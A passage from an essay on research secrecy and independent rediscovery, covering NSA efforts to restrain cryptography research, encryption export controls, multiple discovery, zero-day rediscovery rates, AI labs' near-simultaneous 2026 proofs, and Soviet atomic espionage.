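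In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled a symposium with several important cryptography papers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts how a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the presentations might expose the authors and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure that the universities' lawyers would stand behind the speakers, and the government took no action.

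The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and concluded that Meyer had acted alone. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the senators also found that vague federal rules had created uncertainty that "in itself is not conducive to creative scholarly work". Meyer's warning was plausible because export law controlled technical information as well as equipment, and presenting such information to an audience that included a foreigner might count as an export. No official had made a decision that the researchers could appeal.

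In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that allowed him to discuss the invention only with agents of the US government. The order gave no reason or end date and didn't explain how to appeal. He couldn't easily have complied, because he had put some of the material in a grant proposal and the department secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The order also required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. The university protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

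Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted this order in October 1978 and granted the patent in early 1980.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved Nicolai's order himself after his reviewers disagreed about the danger, because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. Ordinary classification rules today favor leaving information unclassified when there is doubt. Inman also thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair, because people who seek patents want to profit from their ideas, and Davida could not have received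 an order if he had simply published. He was right about the law, but this meant that the same information could be kept secret under the Act if its inventor applied for a patent, yet remain free if the inventor only published it.

Afterwards the NSA required a board of senior employees to approve any request for a secrecy order. It also reviewed its existing orders, and by 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on cryptologic inventions more than 40 years old. The agency made these changes itself. Neither the Secretary of Commerce nor any court ruled on the orders against Davida and Nicolai.

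### The case for restraint and the case against

Inman responded to the uproar in October 1978 by giving *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He indicated that the agency would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had held over nuclear information. In a speech the following January, he described two dangers. The NSA reads foreign messages partly because some foreign ciphers are weak, and published research could lead other governments to strengthen theirs. Academics might also discover principles that American cipher machines already used, and so help someone attack those machines.

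According to Wallerstein, the second danger could be so serious because a published advance might shorten the life of equipment that the government had expected to use for decades. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes and machines to last until 2030. Inman told Congress that outsiders had so far found nothing the government didn't already know. But his staff worried about what the same people might do ten years later, because "they know where their own thought processes have gone".

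Davida replied that theory and application are nearly the same in computer science. A programmer with a microprocessor could turn an almost abstract idea into a working cipher machine overnight, so a rule aimed at machines would soon reach mathematics. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, told the same hearing that policing ideas was impossible and would do the country more harm than good. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, objected to the NSA's idea of security, arguing that weak civilian communications could themselves threaten national security. That would make independent expertise in cryptography worth supporting.

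Outsiders could examine the researchers' arguments but not the NSA's evidence. Inman said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication in the United States led to the loss of vital information, but that he couldn't describe them in public. He may well have been right, but he was asking researchers to accept a restriction based on evidence they could not see, supplied by the agency that wanted the restriction.

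He did propose better terms than secrecy orders offered. He suggested that restrictions cover only a core of critical information, and that the government carry the burden of proof, get a court's approval and compensate people promptly. Congress enacted neither the power nor the safeguards. The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were already born classified, but warned that they could acquire that status through regulation or agreement if Congress did nothing.

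The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already advised the White House, in a memorandum of May 1978, that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required approval before private scientists could disclose cryptographic ideas. The office thought a review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed, and the government didn't publish the memorandum. A House subcommittee made it public in February 1980.

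### Voluntary review by the NSA

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. It first met in March 1980. The nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so its members could not check whether publication was dangerous. They agreed to assume for the time being that it sometimes was. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, leaving open whether they would recommend one.

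They first discussed requiring researchers to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined the subject, before publication. They rejected this partly because they could not assess the need for secrecy, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

Wallerstein describes the arrangement they recommended instead. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Participation was voluntary, and authors and publishers could publish regardless of the committee's advice. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented the recommendations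 to computer scientists in one of their main journals. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step toward a compulsory one and that the NSA would use the report to support controls.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. If the agency judged the papers correctly, a category rule would have held up 22 harmless papers for each one that raised concerns. Case-by-case review seems to have worked well here, although the record is short and covers only people who chose to cooperate. It doesn't show what an author determined to publish a dangerous result would have done.

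The conditions were also unusually favorable. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency employed experts in the same subject. Wallerstein cautions that other sciences lack these features, and that officials there would find it much harder to judge a single paper. Even in cryptography, the NSA was dissatisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough would slip through. It also saw a risk in running security review at the same time as journal review, because a journal's referees might read a paper before the agency objected to it.

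The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes further conflicts over NSA review of material for open meetings and over government research contracts that required review before publication.

### Research money and NSDD-189

Government funding gave officials another way to influence academic work. In 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research in the United States, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already found no basis for a similar claim. Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but he would not accept secret reviews that opposed a project without explanation.

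In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman told *Science* that the NSA simply wanted to fund the work itself. By Wallerstein's account, the agency had also decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Adleman didn't want the NSA's money, because he thought the agency might later classify his work and cut off his funds if he refused. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, which is critical of the agency, compared the moment to physicists' loss of freedom at Los Alamos.

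The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to this wording when its researcher Ronald Rivest, another inventor of RSA, applied for a grant, and it negotiated a different version. The institute pointed out that it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

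In September 1985 President Reagan set a general policy on fundamental research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary or industrial work. Under the directive, such research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government should use classification, and the funding agency should consider whether that is needed before it awards the money. Researchers then know the terms before they begin and can decline the grant.

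The policy has lasted, and the George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks had revived interest in controlling science. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a presidential directive gives researchers no right to sue and this one makes an exception for restrictions imposed by statute, such as export controls and the rules on Restricted Data. It also gives little protection to a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results private.

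### Encryption code as a munition

Export control was the restraint on cryptography that lasted longest and affected the most people. The State Department listed cipher equipment alongside weapons on the US Munitions List, and anyone exporting it needed a license. The rules also covered technical data about listed items. According to the National Academies report, officials had applied that restriction to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might gain access to the data there.

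Software made these rules hard to apply. By the 1990s a few pages of source code could contain a complete cipher. In 1994 the department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing printed cipher code but refused to let him export the same code on a disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, brought the case that tested the export rules. He had written a program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function reduces data to a short fingerprint, and the rules generally did not restrict such functions. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license. He appealed in 1993, and the department still hadn't ruled when he sued in February 1995. After he sued, the department told him that it controlled only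 the code, not the paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. In December she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. It set no firm time limit for decisions, did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court, and did not require the government to go to court to justify one. The Justice Department's own lawyers had identified largely the same defects in 1978.

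President Clinton had meanwhile transferred control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules still required a license for source code in electronic form but not in print. Patel struck down those rules as well in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with her by two votes to one. The full court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it never became binding precedent.

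Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed the rules. From January 2000, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a license, as long as they notified the government of its location. Companies could sell most consumer encryption products abroad after a single technical review. It's hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because the government had economic as well as legal reasons to relax the rules. Software companies had complained for years that American law restricted their sales while foreign competitors sold strong encryption, and electronic commerce needed the same technology.

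Bernstein challenged the remaining controls, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after government lawyers said they did not intend to enforce the rules against his research. The only appeals court ruling to survive from these disputes is *Junger v. Daley*, in which the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the encryption rules were constitutional.

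## Independent rediscovery: how long a secret idea stays secret

Secrecy orders and export rules bind people within reach of American law, but they can't stop someone elsewhere from having the same idea. The senators who wrote the 1946 Act expected other nations to come up with the same ideas. Premise 3 requires a secret to last long enough to matter. That depends partly on leaks and partly on rediscovery, and guards and oaths can reduce only the leaks.

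### Why several people make the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber, argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Two people or teams had made the discovery in 179 of the cases, and three had in 51. He thought this happened because scientists of the same period inherit the same results and instruments and notice the same gaps, so several of them are likely to make the same discovery.

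Merton also pointed out that researchers often drop a project when they learn that someone else has published, so many discoveries that look unique would otherwise have been made more than once. If a discovery is kept secret, rivals don't know to stop, so they keep working until they make it themselves.

The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone would produce something like Merton's numbers. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 368 apples have no takers, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. The last two figures are close to Merton's 179 and 51. About 42 percent of the apples with any takers have more than one. That percentage is only suggestive, because nobody has counted the discoveries made once or never, and the model assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach.

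Some ideas are much easier to reach than others. People who use the same instrument or program tend to see the same things, and a well-known list of open problems leads many people to work on the same ones. Knowing that an answer exists may help most of all, because someone who knows that a rival has solved a problem has good reason to keep trying after failures that would otherwise seem like reasons to quit.

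### Two discoveries in cryptography

British cryptographers at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the country's signals intelligence agency, found public-key cryptography before the Stanford researchers did. In January 1970 James Ellis, an engineer there, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He had no practical method, and his colleagues didn't find one for more than three years. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined the agency in September 1973 and heard about the problem from a colleague. He recalled solving it in about half an hour. His cipher relied on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Two months later Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public.

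Outsiders found all of this again within a few years. They took much longer to find differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in the open | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A practical cipher using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
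| Key agreement in public | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The first interval is shorter if it ends when the idea was rediscovered rather than when it was published, because Ralph Merkle conceived a scheme of this kind as a student in 1974. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its work until December 1997, so it hid its own priority for nearly 28 years, but the idea stayed out of public reach for less than seven.

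Cocks solved the problem in half an hour, which shows how much depends on who hears the question. Ellis's colleagues already knew that a solution existed in principle, but they lacked a number theorist with a fresh mind. In open research, Diffie and Hellman published a description of what a public-key cipher would have to do, without an example of one, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found one five months later. GCHQ had needed almost four years for the same step, probably in part because secrecy kept the question from most of the people who might have answered it.

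Differential cryptanalysis encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. Some output differences occur more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key. IBM's researchers found the method while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA already knew of the method, so IBM had itself rediscovered it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that the team had strengthened DES against the attack and then, after discussions with the NSA, kept quiet. Publication would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

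Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and that even small changes to the cipher's internal tables usually made it much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack. The tables had been public since the 1970s, but few people outside government studied how to break ciphers of this type until the 1980s, whereas Merkle, Diffie and Hellman were already working on the problem that public-key cryptography solves. The secrecy also harmed designers who didn't know about the attack. In 1987 NTT, a Japanese telephone company, published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

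### The Nth Country Experiment

These intervals measure how long people took to find something they may not have been looking for. The Livermore weapons laboratory tested how long a deliberate search would take. Its Nth Country Experiment, named for the question of which country would get the bomb next, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to use unclassified sources to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

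The team couldn't build or test anything. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists worked out the result for them. They chose the harder plutonium bomb over the simpler type that destroyed Hiroshima. After about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible, and their notes were classified from the moment they were written.

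This is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design could not hold back a competent team for long, though it comes from only one team. The physicists knew that the bomb worked and had learned from public accounts which materials to use. Accurate answers from weapons specialists probably saved them many mistakes. Most importantly, the exercise assumed that they had plutonium, which is the most expensive and conspicuous part of a bomb program. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how long the idea would stay secret than of how long a country would need to act on it.

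### How often people find the same software flaw

Software provides better statistics on rediscovery, because many people search the same programs for flaws and leave records. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies keep some of these secret so they can use them for spying. How much this harms the public depends on how often others find the same flaws, because they could use them in attacks that the agency could have prevented by telling the maker.

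Two studies in 2017 gave different estimates of how often others rediscover a secret software vulnerability. For the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart analyzed about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private collection in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that others discover about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year and 40 percent within 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reported that the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days was under one percent.

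The other study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined reported flaws in widely used software. Schneier's summary, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), gives a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9 percent within 60 days and 20 percent within 90. The summary combines these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds and suggests that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws could account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

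The studies found different rates of rediscovery mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a collection that someone had kept for use, and a collector has reason to prefer flaws that other people are unlikely to notice. The other team studied flaws that had been found and reported in popular products, which many researchers were searching with similar tools. When one researcher finds a flaw in such a product, another is more likely to be able to find it too. An agency's stockpile probably resembles RAND's collection more closely, although an agency that bought flaws in heavily searched software could face rates nearer the higher figure.

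Neither study directly measured how often a foreign agency finds a flaw and tells nobody, which is what a government needs to know. Lawfare observes that this is what worries critics of secrecy, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. RAND's sample was also small and possibly unusual. It would be a mistake to calculate how long flaws last from the collision rate (the percentage of flaws that others find independently), or the reverse. If others found 5.7 percent every year, the average wait would be about 17 years, but RAND gives an average life of 6.9 years, and Threatpost's *zero days have staying power* reports that about a quarter of the flaws go undiscovered for an average of 9.5 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues for a panel that brought both teams together, treats longevity and the collision rate as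 separate questions.

Rediscovery also slows over time. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, others would find about 56 percent of a stockpile in 14 years, but the actual share is 40 percent. Presumably they find the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. For Android, the share reaches 20 percent at 90 days but only a little above 21 percent at 120, so most rediscoveries come soon after the first discovery. One reason may be that several people are using the same new technique, and another is that a repair ends the search. Both data sets stop in 2016, long before AI systems could audit code well.

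### How long a secret survives

A simple model uses such rates to estimate how long a withheld idea will stay secret. Suppose several other groups work independently, each with a constant rate of finding the idea, and their rates add up to R per year. The probability that none of them has found it after t years is then e^(−Rt), and the expected wait until one does is 1/R years.

If four groups each have a rediscovery rate of 0.25 a year, the combined rate R is 1 a year. The idea then stays secret for six months with probability e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and the expected wait for a rediscovery is twelve months. If AI triples every group's rate, R becomes 3, the probability drops to e^(−1.5), or 0.22, and the expected wait drops to four months.

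| Time defenders need | Chance the secret lasts that long | Chance if AI triples the rates |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Defenders therefore can't count on having the full expected wait. A company that wants a 90 percent chance of finishing a repair before anyone else finds the flaw has only about 38 days at the original rate, and 13 days at the tripled one. That can be enough time to fix a browser, but it is far too little to replace encryption across the internet. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does report, though, that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government are now urging a rapid transition to post-quantum cryptography, ciphers that should withstand quantum computers. With a bomb design there is nothing to repair, so secrecy is worthwhile only if the delay itself is valuable.

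The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that usually nobody knows the rates. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 a year, which again averages 1. The chance that the secret lasts two years is then about 0.35, not 0.14, because a hard idea, one with the lower rate, may stay secret for a long time. If the secret does last two years, there is about a 96 percent chance that the idea was hard. A secret's age is therefore evidence of how much longer it will last, and an owner knows least about this just after making the discovery.

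Groups that read the same papers, hire from the same universities and attend the same workshops do not search independently, which makes rediscovery more likely while an idea is new. If a new tool has just brought an idea within reach of one group, it has probably brought it within reach of the others, so the rate of rediscovery is highest just when the first group is deciding what to do. But if ten groups share a blind spot, they may be no more likely to find something than one group would be.

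Who makes the rediscovery also matters. A friendly laboratory does no harm if it finds the same flaw and reports it to the people who can fix it. A hostile agency will probably hide its discovery, so the original discoverer may keep guarding a secret that has already lost its value.

### Whether AI shortens the wait

Several pairs of results in 2026 arrived within hours of each other. In July, two groups submitted papers on the same day showing how to build an efficient form of unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai, a professor in Los Angeles, had heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan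 had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. This time, both groups used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked and redirected the model every two hours, while Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used it through a custom system. Both papers credit the model with the central ideas.

The groups worked separately, but they shared a question and a tool. In the terms of the model, the release of GPT-5.6 raised everyone's rate at once, and several people learned from the talk where to use it. Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem, the first step now is to see whether GPT can solve it.

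A rumor of a breakthrough can prompt others to start competing work, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down, and it carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on a related problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that their progress was slow until mid-August, when AI models began to speed it up. Wright (2026) reports in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* that OpenAI started its own work in early September after hearing a rumor of their breakthrough. OpenAI solved the full problem in a little under ninety hours, using about 10,000 AI agents.

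This should not count as an independent rediscovery, because OpenAI knew from the rumor where to look. OpenAI stated that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The mathematician Terence Tao responded that mere word of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort, and he feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. Concealing the details of a discovery may keep it secret for only days if news of it gets out.

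Two results in October coincided even more closely. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns puzzles that ask whether some setting of n switches can satisfy a long list of conditions. It holds that any method for solving them takes work that grows exponentially with n, as trying every setting does. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on October 16, Anthropic's model and OpenAI's model each found a method that refutes the hypothesis. The companies' papers give the same formula for the running time. If each company made such a discovery at random about once a month, the chance of the second falling on the same day as the first would be roughly 3 percent. A common cause seems more likely. Perhaps models of similar ability were working through similar lists of problems, or one company had heard what the other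 was trying.

Then, on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP differs from VNP, settling an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The result means, roughly, that a quantity called the permanent cannot be computed efficiently by addition and multiplication, although the determinant, which differs from it only in plus and minus signs, can. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that OpenAI posted its proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic.

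It is hard to say whether OpenAI's proof was independent. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026), a Czech news item, calls the two proofs independently developed. 新智元 reports that the companies took different routes, while *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) finds some shared ideas and differences at key steps. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that both proofs compress the problem in a highly nontrivial way and finish with diagonalization, a classic method of building something that differs from every item on a list.

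OpenAI is unlikely to have copied the proof that afternoon. Its paper came with about 440,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, compared with 73,000 in Anthropic's, and it proved a weaker bound on the size of the calculation. A copyist would probably have kept the stronger bound. But a rumor could still have started OpenAI's search days or weeks earlier, as one did for Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic's posting may have prompted OpenAI to release a proof it already had. We can't tell from the posting times when either company began or finished. OpenAI's model probably worked out its own proof, but the two companies probably didn't choose the problem and timing independently.

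These cases somewhat exaggerate how fast rediscovery usually happens, because two proofs on the same day attract more attention than a result nobody repeats for years. They also come from mathematics, where problems are stated exactly and a computer can check the answer. AI should speed up research less where it requires rare materials or a long series of physical experiments. Still, these questions had been open for seven to 47 years, and when one group answered one, another group did so within hours. The two labs' separate discovery of weaknesses in encryption fits the same pattern.

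For findings of this kind, the number of rival groups may matter less than how far the best models are ahead of the rest. If any sufficiently capable model will find the answer when asked, the secret lasts until less careful people have such a model and think to ask. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the encryption news could have had terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

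### Secrets that lasted for decades

Some secrets have lasted much longer than the model would predict. Britain concealed the scale of its wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park until the 1970s, though thousands of people had worked there. Outsiders could not rediscover that secret by experiment, because it was a fact about what particular people had done. They needed documents or witnesses, and the witnesses kept their promise not to talk.

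The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century, starting around 1600. They are said to have carried the instrument in a closed box and blindfolded the mother. Other doctors knew that the family had some way of delivering babies in difficult births, but they were few, shared no literature on the problem, and couldn't examine the instrument. Many women and children presumably died because their doctors didn't have forceps.

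Know-how can be harder to rediscover than an idea. The United States once made a classified material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more around 2000, it had few records of the process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. Modern cleaning removed an impurity from the ingredients that the first makers had never known was essential. The United States took years to rediscover its own secret, even with surviving documents and samples.

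The hydrogen bomb combines both kinds of knowledge. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the principle in 1951, and the American public had no good description of it until Morland and Hansen published in 1979. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb of this type in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Because of Soviet espionage and debris from American tests, the early dates don't measure pure rediscovery. They still show that a government with the money and motive to look for a secret can have it within four years, even if the public doesn't learn it for 28.

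A flaw in a widely used cipher has almost none of these protections. It is a mathematical fact that anyone can test on their own computer, without plutonium or a lost recipe, and governments and companies all over the world pay people to look for such flaws.

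## Leaks, and what secrecy itself gives away

A secret can also get out without anyone rediscovering it. People who know it can pass it on, and outsiders can work it out from fragments the government has published. If researchers stop publishing, outsiders can even infer that a secret exists. The American atomic bomb program leaked in all three ways.

### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and secret communist, fled to Britain and joined its bomb program. Britain sent him to the United States in late 1943, and he ended up at Los Alamos, working on the theory of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a junior physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, worked on the same bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*, Haynes, a historian of espionage, says Hall volunteered to spy. Hall went looking for Soviet intelligence officers while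 on leave in the fall of 1944 and struggled to find any. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, some of the atomic spies believed in communism, and others thought the world would be safer if no country had a monopoly on the bomb.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Intelligence from Los Alamos also revealed that plutonium atoms often split on their own. This rules out the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, because the chain reaction would start before the pieces came together. Plutonium needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the problem was totally new to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to measure.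 The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, followed the American design.

Moscow could also check its sources against one another. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who made models of implosion parts, was a third source on the same bomb. These checks mattered because Lavrentiy Beria, head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that the early reports from Britain were a trap. Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, and they admired what they took to be his intuition.

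The United States did not know how much had leaked. In 2019 Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified another spy in the Manhattan Project, Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). There may be more spies still unidentified, because very little has come out of the archives of Soviet military intelligence.

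### How much time the spies saved

Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Haynes gives no figure but makes the strongest claim, that spying let the Soviet Union build the bomb in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Holloway agrees that spying sped up the work, but puts more weight on the strength of Soviet physics and the shortage of uranium.

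The shortage matters because a bomb needs both a design and material, so it could not be built until both were ready. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. Kurchatov reportedly thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The first reactor built to make plutonium did not start until June 1948. A stolen design could therefore save time only if Soviet physicists would otherwise still have been working on their own design when the plutonium was ready. But the spies also helped with the material. Haynes's main argument is that they reported which production methods had worked, so that Soviet engineers could avoid the ones that had failed for the Americans. One or two years seems a reasonable guess for the time spying saved, though nobody can check it.

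The most important disclosure may have been the bombing of Hiroshima, rather than anything a spy passed on. The United States could not have used the bomb without revealing that it existed. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them uranium miners.

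Even a year or two can matter. Haynes points out that when Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, he gave the Soviet bomb as one of his reasons.

Some of what Fuchs passed on was of little use. He reported early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that anyone who started from them must have failed as the Americans had. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Russian archives support Bethe's argument. Soviet designers kept trying to make the early scheme work until 1954. Fuchs had also passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which became central to the successful American design, but the Soviet scientists didn't see its importance at the time, and the Americans didn't see it until 1951.

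### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released a report by the physicist Henry Smyth on how the country had made the bomb. Scientists on the project wanted citizens to have the facts, and the Army wanted to mark the limit of what people could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let Smyth explain which ways of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, but held back the details. He thought people would soon get the general picture from newspapers anyway. Critics answered that the general picture was the valuable part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. In a 1962 article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth wrote that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the American project began.

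A sentence in the first edition, of about 1,000 copies, disclosed that "poisoning" had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. Poisoning occurs when some by-products of fission interfere with the chain reaction. Groves had considered the Hanford problem a borderline secret. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence.

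The Soviet Union soon published a Russian translation that mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail, and that the United States had to assume the poisoning problem was known. Anyone who compared the two editions would have seen which sentence the censors regretted releasing, which would make the deletion an attention hazard.

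The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. The British edition of 1945 kept the sentence, so a translator with a copy could have included the sentence without noticing the cut. It is also unclear whether the sentence helped anyone build a reactor. The translation does show that the Army couldn't take back a fact after distributing 1,000 copies.

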